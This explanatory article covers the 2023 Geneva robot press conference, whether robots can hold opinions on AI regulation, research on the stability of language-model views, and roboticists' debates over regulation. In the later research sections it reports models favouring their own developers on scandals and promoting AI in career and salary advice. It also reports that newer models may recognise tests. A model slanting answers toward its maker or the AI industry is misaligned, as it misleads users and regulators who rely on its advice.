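# The Disagreement Among Robots and Roboticists over Regulating AI Capabilities

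## What the robots and their makers said in Geneva

The dispute over regulating artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is about whether and when the law should limit what AI systems can do. One side holds that governments should regulate the most capable systems now, before those systems cause serious harm. The other holds that such rules would hold back machines that could do good. The dispute became prominent in 2023. In March, several technology leaders signed a letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. In May, according to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned against expanding AI further until scientists knew whether they could control it.

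At a United Nations press conference in Geneva on 7 July 2023, reporters questioned a panel of humanoid social robots, which have a human-like face or body and are mainly meant to talk with people. One reporter asked about global regulation of the robots' capabilities. One robot rejected limits, another agreed with calls for regulation, and the news agencies wrote that the panel had disagreed.

### The panel

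The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, hosted the two-day AI for Good Global Summit, with the Swiss government as co-convener. The summit looked for ways AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate. More than 3,000 people attended, according to ITU's *Working together for a better AI future*. Global Issues' *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place* (2023) lists 51 robots among the guests, nine of them humanoid. Regulation was already under discussion before any robot spoke about it. Participants proposed a registry of AI applications, a global observatory and new institutions. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, warned that unchecked advances could bring lost jobs and social unrest, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by ScienceAlert.

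The ITU scheduled an hour at noon for the press conference and admitted only accredited reporters. The moderator, Chris Cartwright, said the session would show the "capabilities, and perhaps the limitations" of the latest robots, along with ways the technology might support the development goals, according to the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023). A robot interrupted him between "capabilities" and "limitations" to say that it did not understand. Later another robot, Sophia, stopped halfway through an answer about poverty and stood blinking.

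The accounts differ on which nine robots were on the podium. In April the ITU (2023) had announced Beomni, Nadine, Sophia, Geminoid, 4NE-1, Ai-Da, Grace, Desdemona and Ameca. The names that the UN's news service gave on the summit's opening day don't include Beomni. AFP's photographs of the panel, published with Gulf Times' *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans*, show a robot called Mika, which is on neither list. Cartwright counted "eight, sorry, nine" and mentioned an extra one. The extra was probably Mika, and the remaining place probably went to Neura Robotics' 4NE-1, but none of these accounts confirms that.

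What each robot said is easier to establish. Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023) mentions that the ITU released the unedited recording, which is about 40 minutes long. Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit* is accompanied by a transcript of answers from six named robots.

| Robot | Who built or presented it | Subjects of its answers | Answer on regulation |
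|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Hanson Robotics | Robots as leaders, poverty, journalism, its own "big moment" | None |
| Ameca | Engineered Arts | Fear and excitement, trust, lying, poverty, its "big moment", rebellion | None |
| Grace | Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET | Equality, jobs, robots in healthcare | None |
| Nadine | University of Geneva | Jobs, its "best moment" | None |
| Desdemona | Jam Galaxy Band | Regulation, performing, its "big moment" | Rejected "limitations" |
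| Ai-Da | Aidan Meller's art project | Regulation, feelings, the future of technology | Agreed that some AI needs regulation |

The transcript has no answer from Mika, Geminoid HI-2 or the ninth robot. Geminoid was made by the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. It was an odd member of the panel because it is described in AFP's captions as tele-operated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance.

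Several makers sat or stood beside their machines: David Hanson of Hanson Robotics with Sophia, Will Jackson of Engineered Arts with Ameca, Professor Nadia Magnenat Thalmann with Nadine, and Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET with Grace. "Roboticist" fits some makers better than others. Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics. Meller, whom some news reports call Ai-Da's "creator", had a role closer to a film producer's than an engineer's. He ran an art gallery in Britain from 1998 until 2019, and The Asia Business Daily's *World's First AI Robot Press Conference* lists many people who did the technical work on his robot. Oxford researchers developed its AI, two undergraduates at the University of Leeds built its drawing arm, and Engineered Arts also contributed.

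According to Reuters, many of the robots had recently received the latest generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, and their answers surprised even their inventors. Such conversation usually comes from a language model, an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a reporter's question, the model generates a likely continuation piece by piece, and the robot speaks it. The ITU called the session "spontaneous, unscripted", but the Associated Press, quoted by Slashdot, noted that the organisers had not specified how much of it people had written beforehand.

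### One question and two replies

The regulation question came from AFP, about halfway through. The reporter said that AI had outgrown anyone's ability to set rules for its use, then asked about "global regulation of your capabilities, even though that could constrain your potential".

Desdemona answered first. "I don't believe in limitations. Only opportunities," it said, and proposed exploring the universe together and making the world "our playground". Reuters reported nervous laughter in the room.

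Ai-Da answered second. It said that prominent people in the field were proposing to regulate some forms of AI, and added, "And I agree." It called Hinton a pioneer whose opinions were important, and it advised caution about where AI was heading. It ended, "Urgent discussion is needed now, and also in the future." An Italian reporter then asked the same two robots what they felt when they painted and performed, and nobody asked the panel about regulation again.

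One robot supported regulation, one opposed it, and the other seven gave no answer. AFP wrote that the panel "was split" on global regulation, and Reuters, in the version that The Korea Times ran as *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans*, wrote of "mixed responses" on stricter regulation. Neither phrase is false, but both suggest a wider division than the transcript supports. *Nextgov* columnist John Breeden instead wrote that most of the robots seemed to agree on the need for caution, transparency and even regulation. He could cite both Ameca and Ai-Da on caution, but only Ai-Da on regulation.

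The two robots' replies do not directly oppose each other. Ai-Da endorsed regulation of "some forms of AI" without saying which forms or what kind of rule. Desdemona did not mention regulation and cheerfully rejected limits in general. It used the word "playground" in three of its four answers that day, including one about how it feels to perform, so the word looks more like a catchphrase for a rock-star character than a position on global rules. "Disagreement" is still a fair label for what the audience heard, since one answer welcomed regulation and the other dismissed it.

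Ameca's best-known line, which often appears beside these two as if it were a middle position, answered a different question. A Reuters reporter had asked whether people should be excited or scared by the rise of humanoid robots. Ameca replied that this was a difficult question and that "we should be cautious, but also excited" about what the technologies could do. AFP's story places the line directly after Bogdan-Martin's warning about jobs and unrest, so it reads as a response to her. The UN's summary presents it as an answer about why people should trust robots. Ameca did get a question about trust, from Al Jazeera, and replied that trust is "earned" and that transparency in communication would help to build it.

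A worse mix-up appears in PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up*, which reports that Desdemona answered the regulation question by calling for an "AI revolution" and offering to "lead the charge to a better future for all of us". In the transcript, those words come much later, after Desdemona's creator asked when it would hit the big time and spread its message of beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). The robot responded by announcing an AGI revolution. The speech sounds like defiance of regulators when it follows a question about rules, but it was a performer's answer to a friendly question from its own creator.

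### Hinton, Harari and a mistaken creator

Reuters wrote that Ai-Da had echoed the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called for more regulation during the summit. Harari was on the ITU's list of confirmed speakers, and the robot's general point was close to his. But the comparison was Reuters' own, since Ai-Da cited Hinton and the transcript of its answer doesn't mention Harari. Global News' *Robots say they won't rebel against humans* (2023) repeated the comparison and wrongly called Harari the robot's "creator". Anyone who relied on that version would think that Ai-Da had repeated its maker's opinion, when its maker had said something rather different.

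Hinton, at least, was an apt name to cite, and he has kept to his view. *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (Okic, 2026) reports that at the Digital World Conference in April 2026, he compared AI to "a very fast car with no steering wheel" and argued that regulation must supply one.

### What a system can do and what people do with it

AFP's question combined two matters that the law can treat separately. The preamble was about rules for how people use AI, but the question itself was about capabilities, meaning what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, a language model that can write computer programs has that capability even when a robot uses it only for small talk.

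Capability regulation applies to a system because of what it can do, or because of a measurable stand-in for that, such as the amount of computing power used to train it. Use regulation applies to a system because of what people use it for, such as nursing or policing.

Suppose that Grace and Desdemona, two of the robots in Geneva, ran on the same language model. Under use regulation, Grace would have to meet whatever rules govern patient care, because its builders intend it as a nursing assistant for the elderly, while Desdemona, which sings in a band, would have few rules to meet. Under capability regulation, if the underlying model were powerful enough to be covered, its developer would have the same duties whichever robot used it.

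A person can favour rules on AI's capabilities and oppose rules on its uses, or the reverse, so a plain yes or no to AFP's question is less informative than it seems. Ai-Da's "some forms of AI" could refer to powerful systems or to risky uses. Ameca came closest in the transcript to making the case for regulating uses. Asked about fear and excitement, it said that the answer depended on "how they are used, and what purpose they serve".

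### The makers

The makers spoke up several times during the session, mostly to steer their robots. The sharpest exchange followed a question about whether humanoid robots would make better leaders, given the "numerous disastrous decisions" of human ones. Sophia replied that they could lead with greater efficiency and effectiveness, free of human bias and emotion. Its creator took the microphone to "respectfully disagree". He said that all of Sophia's data came from humans, so it would contain human biases however hard its builders tried to remove them. He then asked whether the best decisions might come from humans and AI together. Sophia now spoke of "an effective synergy", but repeated the claim he had just corrected by saying that the AI would contribute "unbiased data".

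Grace promised that it would not replace any existing jobs, and when Goertzel asked whether it was sure, it said yes. Thalmann had to repeat a question about jobs to Nadine, which had first introduced its creator and then said that it did not sing. None of these exchanges was about regulation, and no maker gives a view on it in the transcript, not even Goertzel, who opposed a pause in AI development.

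Before the press conference, Meller told AFP that regulation was a "big problem" because it was "never going to catch up with the paces that we're making". He called the speed of AI's advance "astonishing". He expected computers to outperform people wherever skill is involved, and thought Ai-Da would eventually surpass human artists.

His robot said that some AI should be regulated and that people should discuss this urgently. Meller predicted that the rules will lag behind. The two statements are compatible, since a person can want regulation and doubt that it will arrive in time, but they lead to different advice. Urgent discussion makes most sense if lawmakers can still catch up. If they never can, they might write broad rules early, or give up on detailed rules and rely on something else. AFP did not report which course Meller preferred, or whether he preferred either. He could have said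 "big problem" because he wants better regulation or because he thinks the effort is futile. His use of "we" does put him among the people setting the pace. On this evidence he belongs in neither camp, and Ai-Da's "I agree" doesn't show where he stands.

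## Whether a robot can hold an opinion on regulation

Ai-Da's "I agree" would count for more in the dispute if the robot, or the software behind it, had a view of its own. The robot's maker has denied that it understands anything. But language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and researchers have begun to measure how consistently the models answer questions like the one AFP asked, which gives some evidence about whether they hold views.

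### How a robot produces an answer

When a reporter asks a conversational robot a question, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The reply may come from a script that people wrote in advance or from a language model. The makers usually give a model a persona to speak as, such as a cheerful rock star or a thoughtful artist, and they may also train it on writing in that character's style. The model then continues the text in a way that suits both the persona and the question. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud while motors move the robot's lips, eyes and brows.

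Listeners can mistake the later stages for signs of thought. When a reporter in Geneva asked Ameca whether it planned to rebel against its creator, the robot rolled its eyes to one side before replying, and some viewers concluded that the question had annoyed it. Its maker, Will Jackson, gave a different explanation to Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*. Ameca's words came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about two seconds to produce a sentence. Jackson's team had programmed the robot to look up and to the left during the wait so that people wouldn't think it had frozen. Because the robot sat low on the table, it still seemed to be looking at the reporter as its eyes moved. "Language models do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad," Jackson added.

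The same mixture makes the ITU's word "unscripted" hard to interpret. The AP's caveat about scripting, which Newsday also carried, does not contradict the ITU's description. Reporters could ask what they liked and a model could compose its reply on the spot, even though people had written the persona beforehand and perhaps prepared lines for the obvious questions.

Hanson Robotics is fairly open about who chooses Sophia's words. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the robot sometimes converses autonomously and sometimes uses words supplied by a team of writers. Its prepared speeches combine scripted lines with AI output that a technician supervises, while the company says most of its conversations with people run on an open dialogue system without a script. Two staff members normally travel with it, one of them as its operator. Hanson Robotics' *Sophia* also describes a hybrid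 mode, in which the robot generates some lines itself and human assistants help steer it through others supplied by the writers. Much of that page is in the first person, as if Sophia had written it, and it credits the robot's thoughts partly to "a little help from my human friends". These pages don't establish which mode Sophia was in at Geneva, and they don't cover Ai-Da or Desdemona. They do show that a robot can speak with the same voice and face whether a model or a writer chose the words, so an audience can't tell which by watching.

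### Ai-Da in the House of Lords

Ai-Da's arrangements are better documented for an appearance nine months earlier, on 11 October 2022, when it answered questions in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, for an inquiry into the future of the creative industries. In the official transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022), Aidan Meller explains that Ai-Da used a language model trained on specific data, which gave it a distinctive way of speaking. He said that the robot could answer live, but his team had asked for the questions in advance because the answers were better when the model had more time. *A robot 'artist' makes history by answering questions in British Parliament* (Prakash, 2022) cites a Guardian report that Ai-Da read out typing errors from a prepared script and needed a reboot. If it was reading a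 script, the peers heard a finished text, which a person could have edited or chosen from several drafts.

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said that Ai-Da was providing evidence but was "not a witness in its own right", and she told Meller that he was "ultimately responsible for the statements it makes". A footnote to the transcript describes the robot as a proxy witness for him. When a peer asked whether Ai-Da understood empathy, Meller replied, "She does not understand, full stop." He also conceded that a machine with a human appearance was, on some level, a deception, and said that the project wanted people to notice the confusion.

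Some peers were nevertheless impressed. Ai-Da said that it had no subjective experiences, "despite being able to talk about them", and Baroness Bull replied that the machine had self-awareness because it could describe its own deficiencies. Harris (2022), in *Artist robot goes to UK parliament*, wrote that Ai-Da's answer had astonished the committee. Bull's inference is weak because people have written a great deal about what computers lack, and a model that has learned from their writing can produce such a sentence whether or not it is self-aware. Professionals can make the same inference. According to The New York Times, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided that the company's language model was sentient, though his bosses disagreed.

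Lord Foster then asked whether Meller and his robot were "currently in disagreement", almost the same question that would come up in Geneva. Ai-Da had spoken of artists finding new ways to use technology, whereas Meller thought AI could be creative in its own right. Meller answered the part about creativity but did not say whether they disagreed. Under the chair's ruling, he was responsible for both statements, so there was little disagreement to discuss.

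### Three tests of an opinion

Whether an opinion requires consciousness is a question that philosophers have not settled, and no answer given at a press conference could settle it. A more modest approach is to ask what people normally expect of someone who claims to hold an opinion. Three tests cover most of it:

- Stability: the speaker stays on the same side when someone asks the same question in different words.
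- Independence: the answer is more than a copy of what the speaker's maker believes or wants the public to hear. A speaker may agree with its maker and still pass, provided that it could also have disagreed.
- Responsiveness to reasons: a good argument can change the answer, while a bad argument or a listener's displeasure does not.

People often do badly on all three tests, so passing is a matter of degree. A speaker also needs to pass more than one, since a tape recording is perfectly stable and nobody thinks it has opinions.

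Each of the Geneva robots answered the regulation question only once, so they had little chance to show whether their answers were stable. The wording may also have affected the answers. AFP asked about "global regulation of your capabilities", whereas Nextgov later described the question as whether Ai-Da would support more regulation even if new laws restricted its creative ability. A persona built around art might well answer that version differently. Desdemona was consistent mainly in repeating the word "playground", while Ai-Da's general tone seems steady. Ai-Da told the Lords that technology could be "both a threat and an opportunity" for artists, and Ai-Da Robot's *The House of Lord's Debate*, on the project's own website, attributes to it a concern about "potential risks that are not yet fully understood". Both statements are cautious about technology, but they don't show how Ai-Da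 would answer a question about a particular law.

According to Taylor, someone asked Ameca in June 2023, a month before Geneva, to imagine a nightmare scenario with AI, and it replied that people should "take steps now" to ensure responsible use. That fits its advice in Geneva to be cautious but also excited. Yet the man who built it says the model behind it has no intentions of any kind.

Desdemona has little independence, almost by design. According to The New York Times, Ben Goertzel built it to mimic the language of his books about the future of AI. It once moved him by producing "a reasonable facsimile of his own words". He and several collaborators have also worked on its persona. The United Nations introduced it as a rock star robot with a mission to spread the belief that AI in the creative arts can change the world for the better. A robot with that mission, built to mimic those books,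 would be expected to reject limitations, and Goertzel himself opposed a pause in AI development. Its answer may be a fair summary of his outlook, but it is not a separate opinion.

Ai-Da's case is less clear. It endorsed regulation, whereas Meller said that regulation would never catch up, and this difference could look like independence. But Meller told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had started the project because he was worried about where technology was going and thought it needed more debate. He also said he kept returning to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, so Reuters' comparison of Ai-Da with Harari had some basis. Ai-Da's call for urgent discussion of technology followed the purpose of the project, even if Meller had not dictated its line on regulation.

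Nobody in Geneva offered either robot an argument, so neither was tested on whether it responds to reasons. The nearest case is Sophia's exchange with its maker about robot leaders. After he objected, Sophia changed its conclusion but still ended by promising "unbiased data". Someone persuaded by his argument would have dropped the claim to be unbiased. Sophia answered as a speaker might who wanted to agree but hadn't followed the objection. 9News left out the promise, so in its version Sophia seems to give way to a good point.

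Giving reasons is a different skill from responding to them. Ria, a social robot, argued for legislation over industry self-regulation at a privacy conference covered by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It said that companies are mainly driven by profit, which sometimes conflicts with the interests of society. That is a better argument than anything the Geneva panel said about regulation. But Ria also repeated answers and interrupted the other panellists, and its speech alone cannot show whether a counter-argument would have changed its position.

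### Exchanging the personas

A thought experiment helps show where the two Geneva answers came from. Suppose Ai-Da and Desdemona run on the same language model. One night, technicians swap everything that makes up the robots' characters: the instructions, the special training text and any prepared lines. They leave the bodies, faces and voices as they were. The next morning, AFP asks its question again.

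The robot with Ai-Da's face would very probably now reject limitations and propose a playground, and the one with Desdemona's face would cite Hinton and call for caution. If so, the opinions would have moved with the characters and would not belong to the bodies. It is also hard to attribute them to the language model, since it would have given both answers on both days. That leaves the persona, which can have opinions in the sense that a character in a novel has them. People can describe those opinions correctly or incorrectly, but the writers decide what they are.

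One objection is that people are similar, since someone who had grown up in another family, reading other books, might also hold the opposite view on regulation. That is true, but a person can later examine the views they were raised with, and giving them up usually takes time and some reasons. In the exchange, changing the text reverses the answer overnight, without anyone making an argument.

The prediction could be wrong. If the model still recommended regulation when speaking as Desdemona, in rock-star language, something beneath the persona would deserve a closer look. Nobody appears to have tried this with the two robots, but researchers have tested many language models without a robot attached.

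### How stable the models' answers are

The most relevant test comes from IBM. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) built the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs) and gave it to ten language models from several companies. It covers 20 topics, each with 12 to 38 multiple-choice questions. One topic sets precaution about AI against optimism, and one of its 21 questions is whether there should be more government regulation of AI development. Each answer has a value, called its polarity. "Strongly agree" is −1, "agree" is −0.5, "neutral" is 0, "disagree" is +0.5 and "strongly disagree" is +1, so on this topic negative numbers mean precaution. A model may also refuse to answer.

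The team put every question to each model five times and calculated a reliability score. For every pair of answers, they took the difference in polarity and divided it by two. They then averaged the results over all pairs and subtracted the average from 1. Suppose that a model answers the regulation question with "agree" four times and "disagree" once:

- Five answers form ten pairs. Six pairs match, and four pairs differ by 1.
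- Halving the differences gives 0.5 for each of those four pairs, or 2 in total.
- Averaged over ten pairs, that is 0.2, so the reliability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.

The scale is therefore generous. A model that changed sides once in five attempts would score 0.80, and one that picked among the five answers at random would score 0.60 on average. When the models answered directly, their overall scores ran from 0.89 to 0.99, well above chance. Asking them to reason first, or to reconsider their answer, mostly lowered the scores, but none fell below 0.82.

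These figures measure repetition, since the wording never changed. The survey's index of topical consistency comes closer to the stability test. It measures how far a model's answers to different questions on one topic lean the same way, and equals 1 minus the standard deviation of the average answers. A model that agreed mildly with one side on half the questions and with the other side on the rest would score about 0.5. The models' scores, averaged over all the topics with two opposed sides, ran from 0.36 to 0.62. Those scores look poor, but different questions are not rewordings of each other, and a person can favour regulating AI development while being relaxed about personal data. Kour and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may reflect a nuanced position. The index also favours neutral answers, since a model that answered "neutral" every time would score a perfect 1.

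All ten models leaned towards precaution on AI, with averages between −0.09 and −0.35. Even the strongest average is milder than a consistent "agree", and it came from GPT-4 Turbo, which gave a usable answer only 59 per cent of the time on this topic. The averages cover all 21 questions, so they do not show how any model answered the one about regulation. On this evidence, Ai-Da's reply was closer than Desdemona's to what a language model tends to produce without an assigned character.

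One example from the survey shows how easily such an answer can change. Asked how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B chose "extremely concerned". When the researchers asked it to reconsider, it reasoned that a machine has no personal data and switched to "not at all concerned". Neither answer is absurd, but the choice between them depended on whether the model answered as a person or as a machine, which is what a persona determines.

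The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of models, each before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to disclose a health condition. The researchers used these choices to infer how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values, including honesty and privacy. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and the researchers checked which values came first. The value preferences in the short and long answers correlated only weakly. Alignment improved the match a little, and preferences were steadier on everyday dilemmas than on contested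 public issues, a category that includes AI regulation. All the models were small even for 2025, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and larger ones may well be more consistent. Still, a three-sentence reply at a press conference is a doubtful guide to what the same model would argue in an essay.

### Whether models favour their makers

The independence test is more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot can have two makers. Ameca's words in Geneva could reflect what Engineered Arts wanted from the character or what OpenAI had trained into GPT-3. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) studied the influence of the companies that make the models. It put 25 kinds of question to 21 models from seven companies, using 206 news stories that were each embarrassing to one of those companies. The questions included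 whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more and how regulators might respond. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are gentler about every company. Both differences would skew a plain average, so the analysis adjusted for them. The resulting partiality score measures how much more favourably a company's models treat its own bad news than other companies' bad news. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no favouritism.

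| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The first four results are far too large to be chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. On the five-point scale, xAI's models favoured their own company by about 0.6 of a point, and OpenAI's favoured theirs by about 0.14. A user who read a single answer would be unlikely to notice most of these biases, but the extreme cases are plainer. When the researchers showed DeepSeek's V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, the model denied that this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. "Regulation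 should follow evidence, not competitive panic," it wrote. People who oppose early regulation make the same argument, and it may be a good one, but here it came from a model whose developer stood to benefit. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek.

Their data do not show why the tilt exists. A company might train it in on purpose, or by accident, for example by using documents its own staff wrote. The models might also have developed it on their own. Two findings could each be a sign of growing independence. At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least. Two of Anthropic's Claude models also sometimes told the user who had made them and advised some scepticism. In one case a Claude model declined to recommend for or against a boycott of Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of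 interest". The researchers warn, however, that newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

A model might also favour the whole industry that produced it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, using 20 questions that did not mention AI, each worded in five ways. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. Since nobody knows how often good advice would include AI, the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for closely matched other jobs, and all 11 overestimated more for the AI jobs. Changing only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI one, raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, while the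 real difference between the matched jobs was 2.7 per cent.

This contrasts with the IBM survey, where all ten models leaned towards precaution, though someone can consistently think that AI pays well and needs strict rules. Still, someone who heard only a model's cautious statements about AI would not guess that it also promotes AI in its practical advice. Asking the model to describe its own leanings would not reveal much either. Kour and colleagues found that models describe themselves as more neutral than their detailed answers suggest.

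### The case that newer models have opinions

A defender of machine opinions can accept most of this but reply that it concerns old or small models playing personas. On one established view in philosophy, to hold a belief is to be disposed to speak and act in certain ways across many situations. On that view, a model would hold an opinion on regulation if it reliably favoured regulation, argued for it when challenged and took it into account in practical advice, whether or not it felt anything. The pro-AI bias in salary estimates is already a crude disposition of this kind, since it appears across tasks and in every model tested.

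The IBM survey offers mixed evidence on whether dispositions become more stable as models improve. The more advanced model in each family was less likely to make a large change to its answer on reflection. GPT-4o almost never did so, while the small LLaMA 3.2 3B did in about 8 per cent of cases. But newer versions tended to express stronger views and to be less consistent within a topic. On direct questions, the consistency score of IBM's Granite model fell from 0.56 to 0.42 between versions 3 and 3.2, although GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than GPT-4 Turbo. Several generations of models have appeared since the survey, so its results do not establish what the models of December 2026 would do.

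An experiment could test whether a robot can hold an opinion on regulation. Researchers would ask a current model whether governments should regulate AI capabilities, using dozens of wordings, several languages, and both multiple-choice and essay formats. They would repeat this under a range of personas, including a cautious artist and a rock star, and ask each time for the model's own view as well as the character's. They would then present good and bad arguments on both sides with equal confidence and record which ones changed its answer. Some trials would involve rules that would cost the model's developer money. The researchers would also give the model practical work, such as advising a legislator on a draft bill, to see whether its advice matched its stated view.

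A model's answer on regulation could reasonably be called an opinion if it stayed the same when the wording or persona changed, shifted in response to good arguments but not bad ones, and did not soften when the developer's interests were at stake. Giving the same answer every time would not be enough, because a developer can train a model to give a fixed answer.

If the argument succeeded, the opinion would belong to the language model, so robots on the Geneva panel that shared a model would share its opinion, even if they dressed differently. The nine robots might then hold only as many views as there were models behind them, possibly just one. A disagreement between two characters on the same model would be a performance.

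### Having an opinion and being an authority

A genuine opinion can still be worthless as evidence. Most adults have a view on nuclear power, but few could advise a government on reactor safety. An authority on AI regulation would need to know how the systems work and what rules have done in practice, and listeners would need a way to check its record. Someone should also be accountable for its mistakes. The Lords handled accountability sensibly by accepting Ai-Da's evidence and holding Meller responsible for it.

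Being a robot does not supply the missing expertise, even when the question is about the robot's own capabilities, as it was in Geneva. People are usually reliable about their own affairs, but the same can't be assumed of robots. Sophia said it was free of human bias, though its maker knew otherwise. Grace said it would replace no existing jobs, but employers will decide that, and speaking through a robot in a nurse's uniform gives a language model no special knowledge of the economics of nursing.

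A speaker without opinions can still say something useful. Ria's point about profit and the public interest is right or wrong whether or not Ria believes it, and anyone can check it against the history of self-regulation. Language models now do expert work in many fields, and one might write an excellent analysis of a proposed AI law. Readers should judge that analysis by its facts and reasoning, as they would an unsigned memo, and remember that the company that made the model may have a stake in the conclusion.

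Ai-Da's answer contained very little reasoning to judge. It relied mostly on the authority of Hinton, whose opinions it called important. Hinton can explain and defend those opinions himself, and roboticists can do the same for theirs. Roboticists also have commercial interests. Hanson Robotics, for example, rents Sophia out for brand campaigns. But they know what their machines can do, and reporters can ask them follow-up questions.

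## Where roboticists and AI researchers stand

People who build robots and AI systems have argued publicly about regulation since at least 2016, so the disagreement in Geneva resembled real ones. Most oppose one kind of rule and accept or request another, and few are for or against regulation in general. Their positions seem to depend more on the kind of harm they have in mind than on their field, their employer or how soon they expect very capable AI.

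The evidence is weaker for roboticists than for AI researchers. No representative survey of roboticists on capability regulation appears to exist, so the evidence consists of letters, interviews and testimony from people who chose to speak, some of whom had a commercial interest in the outcome. Social scientists have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, but mostly asked about risks and worries, and rarely about what the law should do.

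### Brooks's reply to Musk

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the biggest risk facing civilisation and that governments should regulate it before it was too late. Two days later, at an MIT event, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks responded, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the same audience that the real worry was people stoking fear of a dystopian future. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology."

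Brooks's remark was partly a joke at Musk's expense, but it also shifted the subject from AI in general to one product on public roads. He added that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". That was true of Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, the best known of them at the time, but it is no longer true in general. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have spent their careers in AI, and all three want binding controls because they fear that people could lose control of more capable systems.

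Brooks set out a fuller case that December in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*. His premise was that AI is one of many technologies that can reach the same goal. Engineers put people on the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without anything they would now call AI. Someone who wanted swarms of killer drones could also build them without it, he argued, so banning AI in weapons would be futile. People who dislike what such weapons do should "work to ban the things they do". He then argued that a law is pointless unless it changes at least one person's behaviour, and he challenged advocates of control to say who would have to do what differently and how that would make the world safer. So far, he wrote, he had heard only "we must control it".

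The first of the two arguments relies on AI being "not particularly powerful", as Brooks judged the systems of 2017. That description does not fit the models of 2026, and the argument fails wherever AI can do something no other technology can. The second argument holds however powerful AI becomes, and it remains a good test for any proposal.

Musk's own proposal only partly passed that test. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, pointed out that most news coverage had overlooked what he requested, which was a regulatory agency that would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity" and write safety rules only once it understood the situation. Officials would have learned more, but Musk did not specify what any developer would then have to do. The 2023 pause letter did specify who should stop doing what.

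Musk's critics also disagreed with each other about regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected several of their replies. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opposed a new regulator, saying that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He preferred public education and research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted everyone who creates AI to address transparency, accountability and traceability. His group was preparing design guidance and technical standards to help them.

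Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist, citing his own survey of 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom thought that machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. But he wanted governments to start regulating "the stupid AI we have today" at once, because he was concerned about biased algorithms, killer robots and technology companies' hold on personal data. Etzioni also dismissed Musk's fear of superintelligence, but he and Walsh reached opposite conclusions about regulation because Walsh thought that existing systems were already doing harm that the companies could not be trusted to fix.

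### Weapons

Five weeks after calling Musk alarmist, Walsh sided with him on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding. Walsh was a key organiser of an open letter to the United Nations about these weapons. According to UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed it. The published version, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), shows 110 signatures.

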